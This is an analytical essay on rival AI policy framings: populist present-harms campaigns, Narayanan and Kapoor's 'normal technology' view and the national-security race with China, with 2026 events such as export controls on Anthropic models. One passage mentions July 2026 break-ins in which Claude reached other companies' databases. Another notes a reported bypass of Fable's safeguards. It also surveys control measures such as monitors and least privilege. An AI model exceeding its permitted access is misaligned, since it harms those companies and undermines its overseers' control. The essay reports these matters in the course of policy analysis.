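A company can answer a charge of bias by retraining its model or withdrawing a product, but neither step would satisfy someone who thinks the company has too much power, or who is paying more for electricity because of a data center. So when AI Populists call for "accountability," they mean antitrust cases and subpoenas, while the AI safety faction means tests of models. Higher electricity prices also affect nearly every household on the grid, whereas a biased hiring tool harms only some applicants.

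Gebru and colleagues had already listed concentrated power among their three harms in 2023. The emphasis later shifted to household costs, and different organizations took up the argument. On Election Day, WIRED published an interview with New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, about data centers, generative AI in schools and private surveillance, under the headline "Our Risk, Their Reward" (MacFie, 2026). These subjects have little in common technically, but the headline connects them through the question of who bears the risk and who profits.

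Guardrails Alliance, a political group that launched in June 2026, works from the same idea. Blavity reported that technology workers and labor unions backed it, and the group's *Who we are* describes the goal as a grassroots coalition of workers, parents and advocates. Shaunna Thomas, one of its leaders, said people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. That wording is likely to rally progressives and put off Republicans who share their worries about children or electricity bills.

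In November, an adviser to the group took its analysis to the AI safety movement in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear extinction from AI. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) describes AI safety as a campaign to check corporate power. The central argument of the adviser, who managed Mamdani's general-election campaign, is that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also cut AI companies' profits. She concludes that advocates should expect opposition from every frontier company, including Anthropic, and prepare for a struggle that lasts decades after the first law passes.

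She extends the argument to present harms. She argues that laws against using AI to deny health benefits, replacing workers without compensation, or putting chatbots in schools would cost the same companies money and address harms that weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe. This gives people with different fears a common opponent, which is a strong basis for a coalition but a weaker one for choosing laws, because a rule can reduce a company's profits without making its models safer.

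### What victims bring to a coalition

Campaigns about present harms can recruit people who have already been harmed, whom campaigns about human survival lack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 demonstration outside Anthropic's office, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, protested against the AI race. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organizers on the left put the people most affected at the center because those people "are going to fight the hardest". He expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to draw the crowds.

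Campaigns about harms to specific people can also draw on organizations that existed before AI became a political issue. Teachers' unions have members and dues, civil-rights groups have lawyers, and parents' groups can fill a school board meeting. When the ACLU represented Williams, for example, it already knew how to sue a police department and only had to apply that knowledge to a new tool.

People harmed by AI seek remedies in different venues depending on the harm. A worker takes a complaint about a biased hiring tool to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a household takes a complaint about electricity prices to a state utility commission, and a screenwriter whose scripts were used to train a model sues in federal court. Winning in one venue does little for people in another, and a group with a small staff can't follow them all.

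Allies who agree on the harm may also want opposite laws. Gage finds that the child-safety groups Fairplay and Encode favor a legal duty of care and age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology regard age checks as an identity checkpoint for the internet. Organized labor is similarly divided. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, actors and writers are fighting over training data, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not combined their demands into one position. "Hold the companies accountable" works well as the loose shared story that Hajer described, but it is too vague to settle what a bill should contain.

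### Whether rules for today's harms reduce later risk

People who fear extinction object, more basically, that a law could make every hiring tool fair and every chatbot safe for children without stopping a laboratory from building a system that nobody could control. Bristow and colleagues report that some people with this fear compare such measures to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. His *the flood* describes a draft federal bill that combined safety measures with preemption, which would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety group, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the bill. By Leicht's account, the campaign ignored the draft's safety merits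 and focused on preemption and its alleged links to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. The example shows how present harms can dominate a safety group's message. The group may still have been pursuing its purpose, since Leicht grants that the state laws were strong and that a better deal might have come along.

McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organized constituencies will decide what the law contains. If safety advocates stay out, he says, Congress will leave out their concerns. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose own main worry is extinction, told Transformer that the movement needs "side roads" because it has made no progress by the direct route. Both men have a point about political power, but neither explains how advocates would keep provisions on extinction risk in the final law once their partners had got what they wanted.

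Another reply is that enforcing modest laws trains regulators to enforce stronger ones later. In an interview that Qureshi posted, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, defended the California and New York laws that require AI companies to submit safety plans. She conceded that many companies were already writing such plans voluntarily, but said the real benefit was building regulatory capacity. She was talking about frontier AI, so her point only partly applies to present harms. An agency that investigates biased lending learns how to demand records from AI companies, but not how to judge whether a model could escape its developers' control.

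Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the most developed case that present harms increase later risk. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, even if it would not destroy humanity by itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons.

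They trace several routes from existing AI to catastrophe, none of which requires superintelligence:

- Rivalry between states over AI encourages developers to cut corners on safety, takes money and attention from other dangers, and raises the chance of war.
- Recommendation systems on social media spread falsehoods and deepen polarization, which makes it harder for the public to cooperate in a pandemic or agree on climate policy.
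- Corporate lobbying weakens the governments that would have to regulate AI. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so such a regime would count even if nobody died in creating it.

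Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis, put no probabilities on the routes, and call comparisons between them speculative. Their tentative ranking also makes the argument harder to use as a defense of present-harms laws in general. They consider rivalry between states the most important factor, because it affects five of the six sources of risk in their diagram, while surveillance affects only one. Biased hiring and lending do not appear in the diagram. The argument therefore lends some support to rules on surveillance, lobbying and social media, but the case for fair hiring tools still depends on the harm that biased tools do to people now.

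Müller and Spielkamp propose a broader route, in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy fails to coordinate, and society then cannot deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect this route because it is hard to model, but admit that this charge of bias needs empirical research. They also object that when longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present injustice, although the 1% is only somebody's judgment. This is a fair criticism of longtermism, but it does not refute the survival framing, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten within a decade has reason enough to worry about people who are already alive.

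Sirota thinks the "real" existential risk is corruption, because companies that have bought enough politicians can block the simple rules that would keep AI under control later. Of the replies, this one comes closest to the survival camp's concerns, since that camp also needs legislators who will act against the companies' wishes. His argument would justify campaign-finance and lobbying reform more directly than laws on bias or chatbots.

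## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share many concerns with people who hold the present-harms framing, including discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. The two Princeton computer scientists became known for exposing AI products that did not work, notably in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, slowly enough for people to keep control of it without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs.

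In this framing, even technologies as significant as electricity and the internet count as normal, and Narayanan (2026), in his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. Proponents describe AI today as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that governments treat it as one. A reader can accept one of these claims without the others. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do.

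### Why the effects should come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies these stages to legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Researchers can improve models within months, but the later stages depend on people changing how they work.

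Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The benefits came after they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. The gains did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further in fields such as medicine, where failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to wait. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using the doctor's diagnosis to make its prediction.

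High test scores do not remove the delay. In his lecture, Narayanan described an agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely hand those tasks over. If it might fail at any task three times in ten, it is nearly useless for automation, yet the usual benchmarks give the same score in both cases. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

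### Capability, power and control

In the survival argument, more capable AI systems become more powerful, which leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people can keep a capable system from gaining much of it. Those who fear superintelligence generally doubt this, so they focus on alignment.

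Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a machine mind far above the human one. They argue that people today are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors because of tools and knowledge, with little change in biology. They see AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with AI. This comparison favors their conclusion, since any improvement in AI also helps the people who use it. Even so, they grant that people working with AI have little advantage in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to resemble chess.

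"AI as Normal Technology" makes two falsifiable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public, and its trend line showed them matching the best human forecasters in mid-2027. A tie would not refute the forecasting prediction, but little further progress would then be needed to refute it.

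Their idea of control takes in much more than alignment or a person approving every action:

- Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors can call in a person when its behavior changes.
- Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent can reach only the data and tools that its task requires.

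"AI as Normal Technology" argues that alignment is a weak defense against misuse because a request often doesn't show how the model's output will be used. A persuasive email may be marketing or the first step of a fraud, depending on the sender's plans. Spam filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect commercial caution to limit the risk. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The break-ins of July 2026 are a problem for this argument, because nobody had decided to trust Claude with other companies' databases. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restricting access, but not their early confidence in companies' precautions.

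### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because its likelihood depends on events that have not happened yet. The risk from AI seems at least partly like that of nuclear war, because it depends on what many companies, governments and criminals will decide to do with AI, and research today cannot measure those decisions.

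"AI as Normal Technology" argues that numerical estimates of AI catastrophe are unreliable because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to calculate from. It therefore favors policies that would help whichever view turns out to be right. Some would reduce uncertainty, such as research into how attackers use AI, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. Others would build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders, and hospitals can use AI to find security holes in their own networks.

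"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the use of licenses, export controls or bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The paper argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that as building it gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more developers. It also argues that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in fewer companies. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects them all.

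"AI as Normal Technology" favors open models and greater competition, which puts it in direct conflict with anyone who wants governments to supervise a handful of laboratories closely. The paper admits that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson brought the question to a wider audience in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He accepted the normal-technology account of the economy but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) answered that the normal-technology view had never relied on slow diffusion as a defense against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to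 adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was extremely costly, but inspectors could at least track enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

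A few months may still be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that early testing could give defenders time to prepare. A harder problem for their proposal is that resilience requires Congress, agencies, hospitals and software companies to act together. They acknowledge that the American government has done little of this, and that restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone. Their plan requires the government to work much better than it does now, so it may be no more practical than the licensing it is supposed to replace.

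### Fast capabilities and slow diffusion in late 2026

AI capabilities grew very quickly in 2026. Leading models scored below 1% on the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it was released in March. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

AI's progress in mathematics challenged Narayanan's expectations more seriously. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections that people associate with great discoveries, though he offered his explanations for this only as hypotheses. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof used an entirely new construction.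 Narayanan had expected AI to do best in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But he had also treated creativity as a barrier, and this proof is strong evidence that the barrier is lower than he thought.

The economy changed much less. About a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

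These figures fit the essay's forecast well. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Software engineering, where adoption has been unusually fast, also fits the forecast so far. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for whether it works. He also found that companies blaming layoffs on AI were under financial pressure. Still, the adoption figures do not rule out faster change later, since reaching a quarter of businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release is quick compared with electricity.

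Slow diffusion through the economy is also weak evidence about AI companies themselves, where the people who build a new model can start using it the same day. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI may already be speeding up research at these companies considerably. Narayanan answers that the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Even a brilliant system would have to put a new drug through clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. Such obstacles are a good reason to doubt sudden cures or mass unemployment, but they are less reassuring about a system that breaks into computers, since that requires neither trials nor customers.

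Much therefore depends on whether AI can take over AI research. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes an August 2026 report that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though it describes the evidence as early and based on two case studies.

### Common ground and remaining disputes

*AI 2027*, which also appeared in April 2025, is a scenario by forecasters who expect progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research. The two teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found few. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that developers should face independent audits, and that governments should watch for rapid improvement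 that a company is keeping secret.

Both sides also agreed on what would settle the dispute. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They said AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

The joint forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 already looks doubtful, because the autumn's mathematical proofs came more than two years before that date. The forecast may still hold on a strict reading, since mathematics is not laboratory science and people chose the problems.

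Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has moved further from the normal-technology view. In the joint essay, his median date for strong AGI was 2030. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, his opponent in that discussion, put full automation around 2040 but still gave a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Someone can thus expect gradual change and still think a sudden break is likely enough to plan for.

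In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six parts of the original essay. Among other things, it denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can be enough without alignment. It also objects to setting aside a danger because it is speculative or not immediate. A government that waited for the uncertainty to clear might have no time left to act.

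Another criticism is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume the forecast their argument depends on. The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) that the debate comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability, because the answer determines almost by definition whether human jobs survive. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say they expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence points the other way, and they note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that opposed worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

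The charge of circularity is too strong, because a default assumption is not circular if the people who hold it say what would make them drop it. In July Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. But the assumption is still a problem for policy, because legislators have to decide before they know whether a discontinuity is coming, and they can't learn that from the history of electricity.

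### An expert audience without a mass following

This framing has practical advantages for regulators. Aviation and medical agencies already know how to audit a product, investigate an accident and withdraw approval, and they can act without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. The framing also gives officials in many agencies a role, whereas a licensing regime for frontier AI would concentrate authority in one place.

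The framing has an influential audience. More than 75,000 researchers, policymakers, journalists and enthusiasts read the pair's newsletter, according to Narayanan's biography for the lecture, and in October the New York Times published an interview with him, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (Klein, 2026). But this is an expert audience. The framing has no identifiable victim like Robert Williams, whom Detroit's police wrongly arrested, and no threat that would frighten people into protesting. The future patients of a hospital with better security do not know who they are, so they are unlikely to organize to demand funding for it.

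Narayanan and Kapoor could in principle ally with either larger camp. Like the AI safety movement, they want transparency and audits, but they disagree with it about licensing and open models, as the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill showed. They share the present-harms camp's concern about inequality, and they suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Some writers in that camp, like Narayanan and Kapoor, also dislike talk about superhuman minds. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that both panic about rogue AI and utopian hype depend on broken metaphors that derail regulation.

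But "normal" can sound like an instruction to accept what AI companies are selling. The education writer Audrey Watters titled her November 2026 talk for a series on AI in education *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). A framing in which the spread of AI through the economy is generally good offers little to teachers who want to keep chatbots out of their classrooms.

The word "normal" also makes the essay easy to cite against regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor support. A company could quote their opposition to drastic intervention and leave out their support for incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections. A course page at Aalborg University in Denmark, written for teaching rather than lobbying, shows how easily the argument can be oversimplified. The page says that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, existing institutions can keep AI under human control, and concludes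 that if they are right, Denmark can rely more on adapting the rules it has. But the essay calls the choice between regulation and innovation false, and recommends that governments adopt new reporting requirements, hire more technical staff and have the power to intervene as new dangers appear.

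## AI as a matter of national competition and security

People who see AI as a matter of national competition and security care less about whether it is a normal technology than about which country has the most capable AI. American proponents argue that more capable AI makes an economy more productive and an army more effective, and that the leading country sets the standards others adopt. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as promising "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem.

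People who see AI as a matter of national competition also argue that a rival will build the technology anyway. American law does not bind Chinese laboratories, and by December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A rule that delayed only American companies would therefore change who first had a dangerous capability without preventing its development. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, is one example. Because an American company built it first, American banks and software firms had some time to repair their systems. If a Chinese laboratory had been ahead, its government might have had that time to attack them.

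This is a strong argument against halting research only in the United States, but a weaker one against a short test before release, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

### Growth or security

Investors and defense specialists both talk about beating China, but they want different things from the government. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the growth argument, in which companies win the race if the government stays out of their way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his essay against AI safety regulation, which calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". His firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that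 "runs on the American technology stack", which makes selling American chips abroad part of winning.

Advocates of the security argument want the government to do much more. David Feith told a Senate committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year (Feith, 2026). But he warned that this lead "is not self-executing" and wanted export controls to preserve it.

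Chip sales therefore divide the two groups. Nvidia calls the export controls "misguided", while Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration let the company resume some sales to China. People who accept the security argument can also support restrictions on American laboratories, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Such restrictions are harder to support for people who think regulation itself would make the United States lose the competition.

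Critics dispute that the United States and China are in the kind of race Washington imagines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries, not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at all tasks (Chan, 2026). Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. If these critics are right, the two countries are still economic and military rivals, but a few weeks' delay is unlikely to decide either one's future.

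Some people who warn about China also profit from the warning. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The magazine Transformer grants that some advocates have legitimate concerns. It is not a neutral judge, because its main funder has financed work on catastrophic AI risks.

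### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 essay by the legal scholar Claire Boine, traces the AI race to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his time, by four games to one, and more than 200 million people watched. Go is an ancient Chinese game of great cultural importance, and the program belonged to Google, whose services China blocked. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities banned live coverage.

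Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, suggested that the matches had influenced the plan's timing and ambition. He called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space program in 1957.

Americans took up the comparison. A 2018 article in WIRED cited Lee and warned of an "AI Cold War". In 2021 a commission created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt reported that the Go defeat had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. It also warned that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and it later authorized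 up to $2 billion a year in military aid for Taiwan. Boine argues that the cold war story made export controls seem natural and cooperation seem naive, and that the resulting policies probably encouraged China to race harder.

The evidence for the Chinese half of this story is thin. Lee was well placed to observe the reaction, but he applied the label in a book published after the plan. Ke Jie's defeat came only two months before the plan, which is very little time to write a national strategy, so it is very unlikely to have prompted it, though Lee Sedol's defeat might have. Boine concedes that the plan never mentioned the United States and that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time. Canada's was the first, in March 2017.

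Boine's evidence about the United States is better. The commission cited the Go match in its report, so the people who wrote the recommendations at least knew the story. She also usefully compares China with Canada, which wanted to lead in AI too but provoked no reaction from Washington. But China was a military rival with a vast economy, which could explain the difference without any story about Sputnik. The chip subsidies are her weakest evidence. A global shortage had been closing car factories since 2020, and Congress would have worried about dependence on Taiwan even if AlphaGo had lost.

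Transformer links the Biden administration's October 2022 chip export controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. The controls were partly a response to the fear that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Some of the thinking behind the survival framing thus entered policy as a reason to stay ahead of China.

Boine shows that the Sputnik story influenced how officials described the problem, but she mostly shows that the laws came after the story, not that the story caused them. The label's later use also suggests that it did not determine the policy response. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, policymakers and commentators widely called that a Sputnik moment too, American Affairs notes, but this time the comparison supported deregulation. Sacks said the release proved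 Trump right to have repealed Biden's AI order. Trump had repealed it on the day of the release, so the supposed shock served to justify a decision he had already made.

### From safety to security in 2025

Governments made safety the priority at the first global AI summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance rejected that emphasis at the Paris AI Action Summit. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain did not, and Britain complained that the declaration did not adequately address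 national security.

Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It gained a joint team with the Home Office to work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it continued its work on loss of control and that July launched an international fund for alignment research.

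The American change went further. In March 2025 WIRED reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners had dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department told it to look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities. The department also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which made it partly an advocate for the companies it tested.

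Even so, the center kept its main job of testing models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily submitted models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. In both countries, the renaming hurt the present-harms framing more than the survival framing, because fairness disappeared from the mandate while tests for catastrophic misuse could continue as security work.

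### Early access and export controls in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework meant to give American companies largely free rein so they could outpace China. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, the administration seemed rattled after Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting. By early May, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was about to embrace the kind of oversight it had criticized under Biden.

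Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but canceled the event. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the reversal to lobbying by technology billionaires. The administration was divided between growth and security. An official told The Daily Beast that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order did not go far enough.

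Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2. Under The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* interpreted the order as a victory for officials who wanted faster development.

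That reading looked doubtful ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department first restored access for selected partners, according to Tech Policy Press, and had lifted the restrictions by July 1 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In the meantime, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request.

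The official reason for the export controls was a security flaw. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) gives a similar official account. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the demonstration had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

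The Council on Foreign Relations reports two other explanations. Some people thought the trigger was Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw a continuation of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The EFF, a digital rights group, takes that view and describes earlier sanctions on Anthropic as retaliation. The dispute may explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, but not why the government limited OpenAI's model at all.

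Adam Conner, the main proponent of the view that these steps amount to licensing, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company could treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner pointed out in an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. "Licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated these releases, though a licensing law would have given companies published criteria and a right of appeal.

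### What made the controls possible

The timing suggests that new capabilities started the change. American officials and executives had talked about a race with China since 2017, often to argue against regulation, and the White House was still doing so on March 20. That framing had not changed, so it cannot by itself explain a reversal within weeks. Mythos can explain the reversal because it gave bankers and officials a specific danger to worry about. Personnel also mattered, as Sacks had left his post. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial system.

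The security framing helps explain the form of the controls. People who feared extinction had been asking for licensing since 2023, but no federal agency had a general power to license AI models. Just Security argues that any attempt to require permits without a law behind it would have failed in court. Once officials described Mythos as a cyber threat, the matter fell to the NSA, the Treasury and Commerce, which already had staff and legal powers. Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts that when the understanding of an issue changes, different institutions become involved. Biden's 2023 order had also relied on a defense law to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

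The existing export rules were a poor legal fit. The Harvard Law Review doubts that letting foreigners use a model counts as an export under them. The government might have had a better legal basis in a Biden-era rule that created an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

The controls also gave people worried about extinction less than they had asked for. The NSA's threshold measures cyber capability, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking could fall below it. The framework also leaves out open models, including the leading Chinese ones, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the June order against Anthropic "baffling". In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s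 Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he contrasts the order with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on chips for China.

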